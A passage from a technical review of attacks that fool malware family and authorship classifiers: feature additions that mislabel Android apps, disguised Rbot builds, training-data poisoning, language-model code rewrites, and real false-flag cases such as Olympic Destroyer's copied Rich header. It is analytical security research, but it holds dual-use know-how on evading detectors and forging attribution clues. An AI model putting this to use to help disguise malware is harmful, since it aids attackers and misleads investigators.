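These were lists of numbers, however, not working apps. The team rebuilt only one app, by hand, and confirmed that RevealDroid assigned it to the wrong family. They designed the change to leave the app's behaviour intact, but do not report testing whether it still worked.

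The count of changes also includes some apps that RevealDroid had already mislabelled. In 12 families, the average number of changes was below one because some apps needed none. For the Fakengry family, the average was 0.6, so roughly 40% or more of its apps already had a wrong label. Those apps are evidence of the classifier's accuracy, not of the attack's effect.

### What the attack reveals about decision boundaries

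A decision boundary is the place in feature space where the predicted label changes. For an app with features $x$, the distance to the nearest boundary can be expressed as the smallest number of features that an attacker has to add:

$$k(x) = \min\{\|\delta\|_0 : \delta \ge 0,\; f(x+\delta) \ne f(x)\}$$

Here $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of features that change, and $\delta \ge 0$ means that the attacker can only add. For most of the apps that RevealDroid had labelled correctly, $k$ was 1.

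Calleja and colleagues compared an app from the GinMaster family with apps from another family, DroidKungFu. Adding all the DroidKungFu features that the GinMaster app lacked would have taken between 500 and 16,000 changes, and an exact match would also have required removing some features. Yet the search changed the app's label with one addition, because the app was close to the classifier's boundary even though the DroidKungFu apps were far away. The 88% accuracy measures the share of apps on the right side of a boundary, not how near they are to it.

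This is partly because a decision tree tests one feature at a time, and an early test can settle the label regardless of the other features. In this tree, any app that referred to one particular system event received the label BaseBridge, so adding that reference was enough to get an app from any other family mislabeled. The attack failed only for BaseBridge, because the attacker was not allowed to remove the reference.

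One rule in one tree could therefore account for all 28 successes and the single failure. The tree had other weak points too, because the reference to this event was the most common addition for only 15 of the 28 families. For the other 13, the search most often added something else. The result for BaseBridge is not evidence of robustness, because it depends on the ban on removing features.

The main experiment tested untargeted evasion, so it is weak evidence about imitation. Nine families never appeared as the wrong label. Calleja and colleagues conclude that these families can never be targets, but the search was not aiming at them, so this claim is too strong. The search might also get apps from family A classified as family B without finding a way to do the reverse. When the team later aimed at chosen families, success varied greatly between pairs. For example, apps from six families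 could all pass for a family called Kmin.

### A second classifier as an alarm

Calleja and colleagues also tested a defence. They built a second classifier from several decision trees, each using a different random portion of the features, and combined the trees' votes. If the result differed from the original classifier's, they treated the app as suspicious.

With 14 trees, the method caught 99.1% of the altered feature lists with about one to three changes, but fewer when the attacker made more changes. It raised false alarms on 8% to 13.5% of unaltered apps, depending on the number of trees. If one app in a hundred had been altered, about nine out of ten warnings would be false. The team considered the false alarm rate acceptable because missing an important sample is worse in triage than checking an ordinary one, but the extra checks would take up some of the time triage is supposed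 to save.

The altered lists were made to fool only the original tree. The experiment did not include an attacker who knew about the second classifier and could therefore search for changes that fool both.

### One Windows program and twelve target labels

Kucuk and Yan tested imitation directly by building working programs. They collected 25,200 Windows malware samples from 12 families, plus 519 benign programs that they treated as a thirteenth class. They then trained three random forests, one on instruction frequencies, one on the list of imported functions, and one on system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system while it runs.

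They altered one program, Rbot, which lets an attacker control infected computers remotely. They tried to make the classifier assign it each of the 12 other labels, which were "benign" and 11 other malware families.

| Features | Average F1 score on ordinary files | Target labels reached | Target labels not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction frequencies | 0.893 | 9 of 12 (75%) | Bagle, Ldpinch, Lmir |
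| Imported functions | 0.878 | 10 of 12 (83.3%) | Bagle, Vundo |
| System calls | 0.924 | 11 of 12 (91.7%) | Vundo |

The percentages, 75% to 92%, are therefore shares of target labels for versions of a single malware program, Rbot, and not estimates of the share of malware on which the attack would work. Kucuk and Yan chose Rbot because its source code was public. Even if they had picked it at random, one success in one attempt would give a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 100% for the share of programs that an attacker could disguise at all.

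Results for other programs could be very different. *Phantomware* (2026) tested 11 existing attacks against a malware detector and obtained between 2 and 155 evasive files per family. Each attack failed on every sample from at least one family. The experiment tested detection, not family classification, but it shows that results from one family, let alone one program, may not hold for others.

The table is also a poor basis for ranking the three kinds of features. The attack's results differ by only one or two target labels between classifiers, and it achieved every label against at least one of them. Kucuk and Yan suspect that the three failures against the instruction-frequency classifier occurred because those families had few samples. They do not report whether a file made to fool one classifier would also fool the other two. They suggest that a combination of different classifiers would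 be harder to deceive, which seems likely, but they did not test it.

### Access to source code and checks of behaviour

Kucuk and Yan assumed that the attacker had the malware's source code and samples from the target family, knew which type of feature the classifier used, and could query the classifier repeatedly. They call this a black-box attack, but knowing the feature type makes it gray-box. It is reasonable to assume that someone who writes malware has its source code, but someone who buys a finished program may not.

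The researchers also added the original Rbot sample to the training data so that the classifier would label it correctly before the attack. A wrong label for a new version was therefore more likely to result from the changes than from an error the classifier would have made anyway.

To check that the altered programs still worked, the researchers ran them on an isolated computer and sent them six commands, including one to log in and one to list the contents of a folder. A program passed if it responded as expected. Every version that obtained the target label from the classifier based on instruction frequencies passed this check. Each of these versions called 72 distinct library functions, the same number as the original. This is much better evidence than Calleja and colleagues had, although testing six commands cannot confirm that the rest of the program still worked.

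The result for system calls shows that even dynamic features can mislead a classifier, because a program can perform extra, harmless actions while its original functions still work. "Preserving behaviour" here means keeping everything important that the program did, while allowing additions. The attack depended on predicting how Rbot would run in the sandbox, so it might have failed in an unfamiliar one.

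The versions that fooled the classifier based on instruction frequencies were typically about five times as large as the original, and the largest was 77 times as large. An analyst who compared them with ordinary Rbot samples would probably notice the difference in size. The versions made for the other two classifiers were hardly larger than the original.

### When detection survives and the family label does not

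Kucuk and Yan's experiment included "benign" as one of thirteen labels, so a single classifier handled both detection and family classification. Many systems treat these as separate tasks. An altered file can then evade the detector but not the family classifier, or be detected as malicious but assigned to the wrong family.

In *A Multi-task Mixture of Experts Framework for Malware Classification, Packing Detection*, Jithin, Anvin Mariya and colleagues (2026) trained three neural networks on features of Windows programs, including malware from 20 families. They tested the networks on 13,280 ordinary files and on 1,392 malware files that a tool had altered automatically. The tool did not target these networks specifically.

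| Network | Detection accuracy, ordinary files | Detection accuracy, altered files | Family accuracy, ordinary files | Family accuracy, altered files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-gate | 99.4% | 99.8% | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| Homogeneous | 99.5% | 99.6% | 95.4% | 88.0% |
| Heterogeneous | 99.4% | 99.5% | 94.9% | 87.6% |

Detection was unaffected, while family accuracy fell by 2.5 to 7.4 percentage points. This drop may be misleading, because the altered files were all malware, whereas the ordinary test set was presumably about 60% benign, like the collection as a whole. If the networks recognised nearly all benign files, their family accuracy on ordinary malware alone would have been about 94%, 89% and 88%, which is close to their accuracy on the altered files.

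The F1 scores are a fairer comparison because they weight every family equally, so the large benign class counts for little. They fell from 94% to 90% for the multi-gate network, and from 88% to about 82% or 83% for the others. This supports the view that the alterations harmed family classification more than detection, but only moderately. The networks' training data seems to have included 853 altered files, which may have reduced the harm.

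Such side-by-side measurements are unusual because most research on evasion concerns detectors. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 detectors of Windows malware but left out family classification. They explain that their definition of robustness covers only malware that passes as benign, and that they would have had to redefine it to cover wrong attribution for families. At least one team has attacked classifiers that use raw bytes to attribute malware to hacking groups, but *EXE-Bench* includes no comparable benchmark for families, and detection scores cannot replace one.

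### A 98% evasion rate for family-labelled files

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, David Košťál and Martin Jureček altered 44,607 malware samples from 17 families and tested whether a detector would call the altered files benign. They report an evasion rate of 98.35% for the "family-labelled" part of their collection. This rate is easy to misread because the families are only labels attached to the files, and the experiment did not test a family classifier.

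The detector, a model trained on the 2018 *EMBER* data, was also weak on these files before anyone altered them. It recognised only 18,750 of them, or 42%, as malicious. Košťál and Jureček calculated the evasion rate from these files alone:

$$\frac{18{,}441}{18{,}750} = 98.35\%$$

This is a sensible definition, but it leaves out more than half of the collection. The published counts make it possible to reconstruct what happened to all 44,347 files in the final dataset:

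| | Missed after alteration | Detected after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Detected before alteration | 18,441 | 309 |
| Missed before alteration | 22,596 | 3,001 |

Altering the files raised the share that the detector missed from about 58% to 92.5%. For 3,001 files, the detector missed the original but caught the altered version. An attacker who could query the detector would have kept the originals of those files.

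The 98.35% rate also combines the best results of six attack configurations, and no single attack achieved it. The researchers ran all six on the collection and kept at most one version of each file, chosen mainly by the score that this same detector gave it. Three of the configurations had targeted the detector. The rate is not an estimate of success against a detector that the attacker cannot query.

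Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered programs still worked and acknowledge that some may be faulty, so the evasion rate for working malware could be lower. A newer detector, trained on the *EMBER2024* data, recognised 97.6% of the unaltered files and was much harder to evade. Most of the leading antivirus products they tried were also fairly hard to evade.

The 98.35% result is evidence about only one old detector, but the collection could still be useful for studying families. Someone could run a family classifier on the original and altered files and count how often the label changes.

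### Mislabelled training data

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025), by Košťál and Jureček, also studies poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a classifier learns from. Evasion only changes the files given to a classifier that has already been trained. To poison a classifier, an attacker must get bad examples into its training set. That could happen if a developer collects files from the internet and labels them with another detector that the altered malware has already fooled.

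For this experiment, the researchers trained new detectors on data from their source collection. Without poisoning, 26.1% of the altered test files evaded detection. When the researchers replaced 0.5% of the training data with altered malware labelled as benign, the evasion rate rose to 92.8%. The 26.1% is not comparable with the earlier 98.35%, because it was measured on a different detector that none of the attacks had targeted.

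The poisoning would have been hard to notice because the detector's F1 score on ordinary test files was 0.996 both before and after it. A developer would have found the problem only by testing the detector on altered malware.

Evasion increased at all tested amounts of added data once at least 20% of the added files were mislabelled. In a parallel experiment on malware sorted by type instead of family, evasion increased only at a somewhat higher share of wrong labels. The evasion rate in that experiment was already 72.9% without poisoning, so it had less room to rise.

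The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% may overstate the danger elsewhere. The collection contained many similar samples, and the detector had overfitted to them, finding only 27.5% of the malware in the collection sorted by type. The altered files used for poisoning and for testing also came from the same attack tools. The detector may have learned to treat traces of those tools as a sign of harmless software. If so, malware altered in another way might not have benefited from the poisoning. Some of the altered files were faulty duplicates that the researchers removed only after this experiment, though they expect the effect on the results to be small.

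The experiment used only two labels, malicious and benign, so it did not test whether an attacker could teach a classifier to confuse two families. Other work suggests that this is possible. *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (2026) reports that code obfuscation can already distort the family labels that researchers derive automatically from antivirus verdicts. Bai and colleagues found that consistent labelling errors damage family classifiers far more than the same number of random ones, and a disguise that reliably produces one particular wrong family would cause consistent errors.

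## Experiments that change source code, by hand or with language models

Analysts rarely see malware source code, but malware authors have it, and some of it leaks, as with Mirai and Gafgyt. Anyone who has the source can change a program's style before compiling it. The best-known experiments of this kind attacked classifiers of source code, so their results apply to malware binaries only if the changes still matter after compilation.

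Many changes to source code do not survive compilation, which discards comments, spacing and the names of variables inside functions. Changes to structure are more likely to survive, although optimisation can rearrange or remove loops and conditions. The choice of functions may also remain visible. A program that uses an outside library normally has to keep the names of the functions it calls so that the operating system can find them when the program starts.

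### Imitation by hand

Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno (2018), in *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style*, asked 28 programmers to edit one contestant's program to make it look like another's. The participants knew C or C++ well but had no training in forgery. They studied code by both contestants, but the researchers told them nothing about the classifier, a random forest that Caliskan and colleagues had built for source code.

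The team trained this classifier on 5, 20 and 50 authors from Google Code Jam. They had first run an automatic formatter over all the code, which removed most differences in layout. The first attempts at imitation succeeded 61% of the time. Participants could then test their forgeries against the classifiers and continue editing, with these final results:

| Candidate authors | Imitation succeeded | Original author hidden |
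|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 76.6% |
| 20 | 70.0% | 76.6% |
| 50 | 73.3% | 86.6% |
| Average | 70.0% | 80.0% |

These percentages are consistent with 30 attempts per classifier, although the paper counts only 27 usable forgeries. With 30 attempts, a 70% rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 83%, and the rise in imitation from 5 to 50 authors is a difference of two forgeries. The second column may understate how easily people can hide a program's author, because every participant was trying to imitate someone else.

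Nearly all the edits were small and local, such as renaming variables, which 25 of the forgers did. Very few participants changed how a program solved its problem. Many of these edits would leave no trace in a binary.

Another 21 programmers acted as analysts. Each judged twelve programs, four of them forged. At first they were fooled by 56.6% of the forgeries and were right about 92.7% of the genuine programs. After a warning that some programs might be forged, they were fooled by only 23.7% of the forgeries, but their accuracy on genuine programs fell to 76.2%. Their overall accuracy was therefore about 76% both times. If forgeries had been rarer, the warning would have caused more mistakes than it prevented.

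The warning also came with a third possible answer, "forgery". Two of the three answers then counted as correct for a forged program, so random guessing alone would have reduced the forgers' success from 50% to 33%. When participants saw a genuine program next to a forgery and had to pick the forgery, they did no better than chance.

### Automated changes to code by 204 programmers

In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) automated the forging of programming style. They used eight C++ contest entries from each of 204 programmers. They attacked the random forest from the earlier experiment and a neural network by Abuhamad and colleagues that uses only the words and symbols in the code.

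The attack was black-box, but the attacker could see the classifier's score for every candidate author. A search procedure tried changes designed to preserve the program's behaviour and used the scores to choose among them. The researchers ruled out changes to layout because these would have been too easy. In a separate test, a classifier that used only layout identified 27.5% of the programmers, but 4.5% after an ordinary formatting tool had processed the code.

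Before the attack, the random forest was 90% accurate and the neural network 88%. Untargeted evasion succeeded for 99% of the programs they had labelled correctly, leaving both about 1% accurate. The average file had 74 lines, and most altered files differed from the originals in fewer than five. In most files, these edits still changed about half of the random forest's features, because one statement can affect many features.

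To test imitation, the team picked 20 programmers at random and tried to disguise each one's eight programs as the work of each of the other 19.

| What the attacker had | Success against the random forest | Success against the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's scores and two files by the target | 77% | 81% |
| The classifier's scores only | 71% | 69% |
| A substitute classifier and two files by the target | 52% | Not reported |

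With 20 or more candidates, chance would give at most about 5%. These rates are also higher than the 47% to 51% that Meng and colleagues achieved with 15 to 30 candidates, even though theirs was a white-box attack. The comparison is loose because the classifiers differ, but it fits the idea that a forger can change more in source code than in a finished binary.

The last row is the most relevant to an attacker who can't query the classifier. Both the substitute and the real classifier had only three training files per author, which made the attack harder. Of the forgeries that fooled the substitute, 79% also fooled the real classifier. But the substitute apparently used the same features and learning method as the real classifier, and an attacker who had to guess these might do worse.

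Quiring and colleagues also reported results for individual targets, which Meng and colleagues had not. Almost every programmer in the sample could imitate a large share of the others. Two targets were hard to imitate against the random forest, but 68% and 79% of the other programmers still succeeded on at least one of the eight problems.

The evidence that the altered programs still worked is better than in the binary experiment, since every one gave the same output as the original on the contest's own test file. Fifteen people who tried to tell altered files from original ones were right 60% of the time, which is compatible with guessing given so few participants.

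Quiring and colleagues caution that a wrong label does not make a programmer anonymous. Their attack stops once another author has the highest score. The true author may still rank close behind, so an analyst who checked the top few candidates might find them.

### Language models as rewriters

A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text and code and can write both, so someone can use one to rewrite a program without a purpose-built attack tool. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (Pordanesh and Tan, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could disguise Java code.

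Their classifier, a random forest using 109 source-code features, predicted which GitHub repository a file came from. A repository can have many contributors, so the experiment did not test whether the classifier could identify a person. The classifier was 95% accurate on ordinary test files, but this figure may be too high. The dataset has an entry for each pair of a method and its test, so one file can appear in several entries, and the paper does not mention preventing the same file from appearing in both the training and test data.

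The two models each rewrote ten code samples in eight ways, for a total of 160 rewrites. By the published averages, the classifier no longer recognised the repository for 24% of the rewrites by GPT-3.5 and 29% of those by GPT-4. The detailed results contain 40 successful evasions, two fewer than these averages imply. The difference between the models is too small to mean much with ten samples. The choice of sample mattered far more: 12 of the 16 rewrites of one sample succeeded, while none of the 16 rewrites of another did.

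Pordanesh and Tan then put 80 of the rewrites back into their original projects and ran the projects' tests.

| Outcome | Rewrites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled and passed all tests | 46 | 58% |
| Did not compile | 33 | 41% |
| Compiled but failed a test | 1 | 1% |

Eight of the 80 rewrites (10%) both worked and evaded the classifier. The evasion rate was 17% among working rewrites and about 25% among all 160 rewrites. Some of the evasion may therefore have come from changes that broke the program, although the two rates cover different sets of repositories. Many rewrites broke the program because the model changed a name or data type that the rest of the project depended on, which would happen less often with a self-contained contest entry.

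A larger experiment with a newer model also produced many broken programs. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite each of 4,072 solutions from LeetCode, a website with programming exercises, in 28 ways. Only 42% of the 114,016 rewrites passed the website's tests.

They ran this experiment in February 2025 with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. No known published test uses a current model. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so they probably break fewer programs now, but it is unknown whether they also hide the author's identity more often.

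A program rewritten by a language model may also carry the model's style. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) trained classifiers to identify which language model had written a C program. Its classifiers were trained on code that models had written themselves, so it is uncertain how well they would work on rewrites of human code. If a classifier could identify the model used for a rewrite, that would do little to identify the person if many people used the same model.

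### Newer attribution models

Dipongkor and colleagues mainly wanted to test how well language models can identify who wrote a piece of code. They fine-tuned seven models, which means they trained them further, on code by known authors. They compared these models with a neural network from 2021 on six datasets, which together contained about 12,000 pieces of code by 463 developers.

The newer models were more accurate on every dataset. The gap was widest on the LeetCode solutions, which are short and often similar. On these, with 198 candidate authors, the best model was 74% accurate and the older network 32%. On the other five datasets, the best model scored between 96% and 100%, and the older network between 71% and 97%.

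They then tested untargeted evasion with the GPT-4o rewrites that passed all checks. The last column of the table is an estimate of robust accuracy based on the other two columns. The table omits two models with results similar to ContraBERT_C's.

| Attribution model | Accuracy on LeetCode solutions | Success rate of the rewrites | Estimated accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network from 2021 | 32% | 42% | 19% |
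| CodeBERT | 60% | 18% | 49% |
| ContraBERT_C | 66% | 16% | 56% |
| UniXcoder | 68% | 25% | 51% |
| Code Llama | 69% | 57% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 74% | 29% | 53% |

Most of the newer models were therefore both more accurate and more robust than the older network. The exception was Code Llama, which the team didn't have enough memory to retrain fully. DeepSeek-Coder, the most accurate model, lost its lead under attack. Dipongkor and colleagues found that the smaller models used many kinds of evidence in the code, while the larger ones relied mainly on a few, so a single change was more likely to remove evidence that a larger model needed.

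This attack was mild, though, because each rewrite made one kind of change and used no feedback from the classifier, unlike the search by Quiring and colleagues. The success rates are also averages over many rewrites, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. The team also tried an existing gray-box attack that renames variables and uses knowledge of the model underlying the classifier. It succeeded 67% to 80% of the time against the five models it applied to. The paper gives no result for the older network under this attack, so it doesn't show whether the newer models were more robust. The comparison also omits RoPGen, an attribution method that trains on altered programs.

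Some language models can attribute code without special training. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave models one code sample from each candidate author and had them identify the author of a new file through tournament-style rounds. Accuracy reached 65% with 500 C++ authors and 68.7% with 686 Java authors, compared with about 0.2% for random guessing. The researchers also report some resistance to existing attacks.

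The code came from GitHub repositories with a single contributor. If the sample and the new file came from the same project, the model may have matched the project's subject or vocabulary instead of the person's style. It may also have relied on the code's length or documentation. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked GPT-5 and other models to pick out their own code from pairs of solutions, and found that success depended largely on whose solution was longer or better documented. Their study used code written by models, not people, but people's code also differs in these ways.

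Recent work on real projects has done little to test deliberate deception. Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, trained a system to judge whether the same person had made two changes to the Linux kernel. Its area under the curve was 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. They did not test it on people imitating a colleague's style or check which changes involved AI tools. The system scored almost as well using only commit messages, which binaries do not contain.

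### From source code to binaries

Let $s'$ be a rewritten source file by author $y$, and let $C$ stand for compilation. The experiments on source code measured how often

$$f_{\text{source}}(s') \neq y$$

Someone who wants to hide the author of a binary needs

$$f_{\text{binary}}(C(s')) \neq y$$

A rewrite that fools a source-code classifier does not necessarily fool a binary classifier, or vice versa. If a rewrite changes only comments and the names of local variables, the compiler may produce the same instructions as before, so the attack could succeed every time on source code and have no effect on the binary's label. Conversely, an edit that barely affects a source classifier could lengthen some text in the compiled file and shift the section positions that Caliskan and colleagues' binary system wrongly decodes as instructions.

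Details of the published attacks suggest that compilation would remove much of their effect. Between 38% and 48% of the changes that Quiring and colleagues used for imitation drew on details such as the target's custom names, many of which a compiler discards. Another 20% to 30% replaced one library function with another, and these changes would often remain visible in the binary. The gray-box attack on the newer models only renamed variables, so its success rate of 67% to 80% is almost no evidence of how well it would work on binaries.

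Quiring and colleagues advise against relying on features that compilers regularly change, such as particular forms of syntax and control flow. Compilers remove an author's real habits as well as forged ones, so an author could be easier to hide in a binary than in source code, but harder to imitate because less of the target's style would be left to copy.

The closest existing test of rewritten source code on binaries is still *On the Feasibility of Malware Authorship Attribution* from 2017, which involved no language model. To apply the newer success rates to malware, researchers would have to measure several things after compilation:

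- how often the rewritten source produces different machine code at all, with ordinary optimisation and without a symbol table;
- how often a classifier trained on binaries by the same authors labels the original correctly and the rewritten version wrongly, with separate rates for evasion and imitation;
- how often the label changes when the original source is merely recompiled with other settings, since the rewrite should not get credit for the compiler's effect;
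- whether the program still works when it has many files, communicates over a network and comes without a test suite;
- whether the results hold for programs that several people wrote or that contain borrowed code;
- how much the rewrite still matters once the author has packed the file.

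## Reported cases of misleading clues in real malware

In the experiments, researchers knew who had written each program and what they had changed. Investigators of a real attack start out knowing neither, so their reports are less precise, but they show what attackers have done outside the laboratory. Some attackers have planted false clues, and others have misled analysts, perhaps unintentionally, by using somebody else's tools.

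### The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Visitors could not print their tickets because the Olympic website went down, and reporters at the ceremony had trouble with the Wi-Fi. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer. It stole passwords, spread from computer to computer and ran a wiper, a component that destroys files.

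Researchers soon noticed resemblances to the malware of several groups. Cisco Talos, the security research team of the network equipment company Cisco, reviewed them later that month:

| Suspects | Resemblance | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lazarus, linked to North Korea | A similar file name, and a wiper that overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes of large files | Public reports described both, so anyone could have copied them |
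| APT3, linked to China | 18.5% of the code matched a password-stealing tool that the group had used | The tool derives from Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
| APT10, linked to China | A function that generates encryption keys | None given; the security firm Intezer knew the function only from APT10 |
| The authors of NotPetya, destructive malware from 2017 | Similar ways of stealing passwords and spreading | Mimikatz again, along with legitimate Windows tools |

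The team concluded that the available evidence did not clearly identify anyone. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* also named no culprit, because small overlaps in code pointed to too many unrelated groups.

The Russian security company Kaspersky then found what looked like much stronger evidence, which it describes in *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*. Its automated similarity system compared the wiper's Rich header with those of other files. This header lists the Microsoft tools that built a program, their versions, and how many pieces each one contributed. The wiper's header completely matched those of known Lazarus files and matched no other file in Kaspersky's collection, malicious or clean. This suggested that the same people had built the wiper and the Lazarus files on the same kind of system.

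Some of the company's researchers were still sceptical. The North Korean leader's sister had attended the ceremony, which made North Korea an odd suspect. Lazarus also protected its programs with passwords of at least 30 characters and kept the passwords out of the files, whereas Olympic Destroyer contained its own password, "123".

A manual check showed that the header did not match the rest of the program. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft development package from the 1990s. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist at that time, and its start-up code came from the 2010 version of the package. A standard build would have recorded the 2010 tools in the header. In a second article, Kaspersky concluded that someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file. The researchers also found another copy of the wiper whose header looked genuine.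 That copy had apparently been compiled in a hurry after the attack had begun.

The mismatch between the header and the program is unusually good evidence that someone copied the header deliberately. Two developers can write similar code independently or borrow it from the same source, but an ordinary build does not produce a header that describes a different program. The mismatch does not identify who copied the header, and Kaspersky left that question open.

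In October 2020, a grand jury indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). Researchers call this unit Sandworm. In the indictment, prosecutors allege that the conspirators studied Lazarus malware in the months before the attack to mimic it. These are accusations, not court findings. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) called the unit's responsibility "almost certain", meaning a probability of at least 95%, and added that the unit had also tried to pass for Chinese hackers. The published evidence for a Chinese disguise is weaker, since Mimikatz can explain the resemblance to APT3 without deception.

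The indictment also attributes NotPetya to the same unit. If that is right, the resemblance to NotPetya was the one that pointed to the real attackers, but it looked no more convincing than the other resemblances. A planted clue can therefore help an attacker even after analysts expose it, because it makes them more suspicious of genuine clues.

### How much a clue can prove if anyone can copy it

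Suppose that analysts suspect group $G$ and find clue $E$. The strength of the clue depends on how much more likely it would be if $G$ were responsible than if someone else were. Let $f$ be the probability that another attacker would have planted the clue. Then

$$\frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid \text{not } G)} \le \frac{1}{f}$$

The header seemed almost conclusive because no other known file shared it. Its rarity makes a coincidence unlikely, but isn't evidence against a forgery. To use invented numbers, if the odds that Lazarus was responsible were 1 to 50 before anyone saw the header, and $f$ was 1%, the header could raise them to 2 to 1 at most. Several such clues may not help much more than one, since a single forger could have planted them all.

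Olympic Destroyer's developers had an easier task than Meng and colleagues, who usually failed to imitate a chosen author when there were many candidates. The developers needed to copy only a header that analysts treated as a fingerprint. A classifier that weighed the header against thousands of other features might have given a different result, but Kaspersky does not report such a test.

### Other people's tools

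An attacker who uses another group's malware doesn't need to change its style. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) describes how Secret Blizzard, a Russian state group also known as Turla, used the tools and servers of at least six other groups over seven years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage* lists some of the earlier cases, including one in 2017 when Turla used tools from the Iranian group Oil Rig.

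In March and April 2024, Secret Blizzard used Amadey, a program associated with a criminal group, to reach devices linked to the Ukrainian military. An authorship classifier could have correctly identified Amadey's developers without revealing who was spying on Ukraine. Microsoft could identify the spies partly because Amadey later downloaded Secret Blizzard's own custom backdoors. A classifier that examines one file at a time cannot use this sequence of events.

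When Secret Blizzard used other groups' tools and servers, confusion about authorship may have been a welcome side effect rather than the main purpose. Microsoft thinks the group used them only to help it spy, and taking over existing access saves the work of breaking in.

### The attack on Poland's energy system

On 29 December 2025, attackers targeted Polish renewable energy farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The Slovak security company ESET (2026) attributed the attack to Sandworm with medium confidence, because the malware and techniques strongly resembled those of earlier Sandworm attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the industrial security firm Dragos reached the same conclusion with similar confidence.

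Poland's national incident response team, CERT Polska, disagreed. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* says that one wiper, DynoWiper, behaved somewhat like Sandworm's tools, but that the similarity was too low for attribution. A script that distributed it used a technique known from Sandworm attacks but shared no source code with the scripts from those attacks. The team gave more weight to the hacked servers and routers that the attackers had used to hide their connections. These largely matched the infrastructure of a group called Static Tundra, which The Hacker News links to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

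In 2026, Britain and EU member states also blamed Centre 16, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. The announcement gives no technical evidence, so it is unclear how far it independently confirms the Polish analysis. If Centre 16 was responsible, the malware pointed to the wrong Russian agency, unless both agencies took part. CERT Polska could not determine whether Sandworm was involved.

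Nobody has reported a forged clue in this case. The attackers may have copied Sandworm's methods to mislead investigators, learned them from public reports, or arrived at a similar design because wipers all do much the same job. Investigators cannot tell which explanation is right from a general resemblance alone, because it contains no contradiction like the one in Olympic Destroyer's Rich header.

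The attackers used a second wiper, LazyWiper, against the manufacturing company. CERT Polska thought a large language model had probably written most of it, found no distinctive features in it, and decided it could not be used for attribution. For the attackers, the result was the same as if a classifier had failed to identify an author. They may have intended this, or they may have used the model only to save programming work. LazyWiper was a script, so the case is only indirect evidence about compiled programs.

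### Unusual languages and compilers

The language a program is written in affects much of what a classifier measures, because compilers for different languages add different supporting code and arrange the file differently. In *Coding Malware in Fancy Programming Languages for Fun and Profit*, Apostolopoulos, Koutsokostas and colleagues (2025) looked for trends in 399,043 malicious Windows programs from a public collection and 2,190 that other researchers had attributed to hacking groups. C was still the most common language for malware, but the hacking groups, which had once used only Microsoft's C++, had added other languages and compilers, including Delphi and PureBasic.

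These observations cannot show why the groups changed. A developer may choose a language because they already know it, or because the same code will run on several operating systems. The trend could also reflect which groups' files researchers collected each year.

*APT36* (Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues, March 2026), a report by the security company Bitdefender, has better evidence of motive. It examines malware written in Nim, Zig, Crystal, Rust and Go from a campaign against the Indian government and its embassies. Most identified victims had several malicious programs on their computers at once, written in different languages and using different ways of contacting the attackers, so if security software blocked one, another could keep working. This looks like a deliberate attempt to survive detection, but it is not evidence that the attackers were trying to hide who they were.

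The variety may also have taken little effort. Schipor and colleagues found traces of AI-assisted code editors, and emojis in the programs' messages, and concluded that the attackers had used language models, which make it easier to write in an unfamiliar language. The results were often poor. One program for stealing browser passwords had a placeholder where the server address should have been, so it could not send the passwords to anyone.

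Despite the new languages, Schipor and colleagues linked the campaign to the Pakistani group APT36 with medium confidence, based on the victims, the group's usual mix of hacking tools, and `warcode.exe`, a program written in Crystal that had appeared in earlier attacks. An unusual language can thus make a program easier for an analyst to remember, even if a classifier finds it harder to recognise.

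### Evidence outside the file

Investigators compare an attack's malware, methods, servers, choice of victims and timing with those of earlier attacks. Cisco Talos lists most of these as standard evidence. An attacker has to change only one file to deceive a classifier, but may have to make several kinds of evidence, including records that other companies hold, point to the same wrong suspect to deceive investigators.

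The US Department of Justice relied on much more than code in its case against the GRU officers. The indictment alleges that they began preparing the malware attack a day before the International Olympic Committee suspended Russia's Olympic committee over doping, which suggests a motive. It also alleges that the conspirators logged into a server in Moscow shortly after the attack to look for news about it. Investigators could not have learned either detail from the wiper, and copying a Lazarus header would not have concealed them.

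But evidence outside the file can mislead too. Kaspersky traced a server behind the Olympic attack to hosting and privacy services that another Russian-speaking group, Sofacy, had used before. The researchers could not tell whether Sofacy was responsible or someone was trying to frame it. Secret Blizzard has also used other groups' servers, which is another reason to be cautious about such evidence, including the infrastructure evidence in the Polish case.

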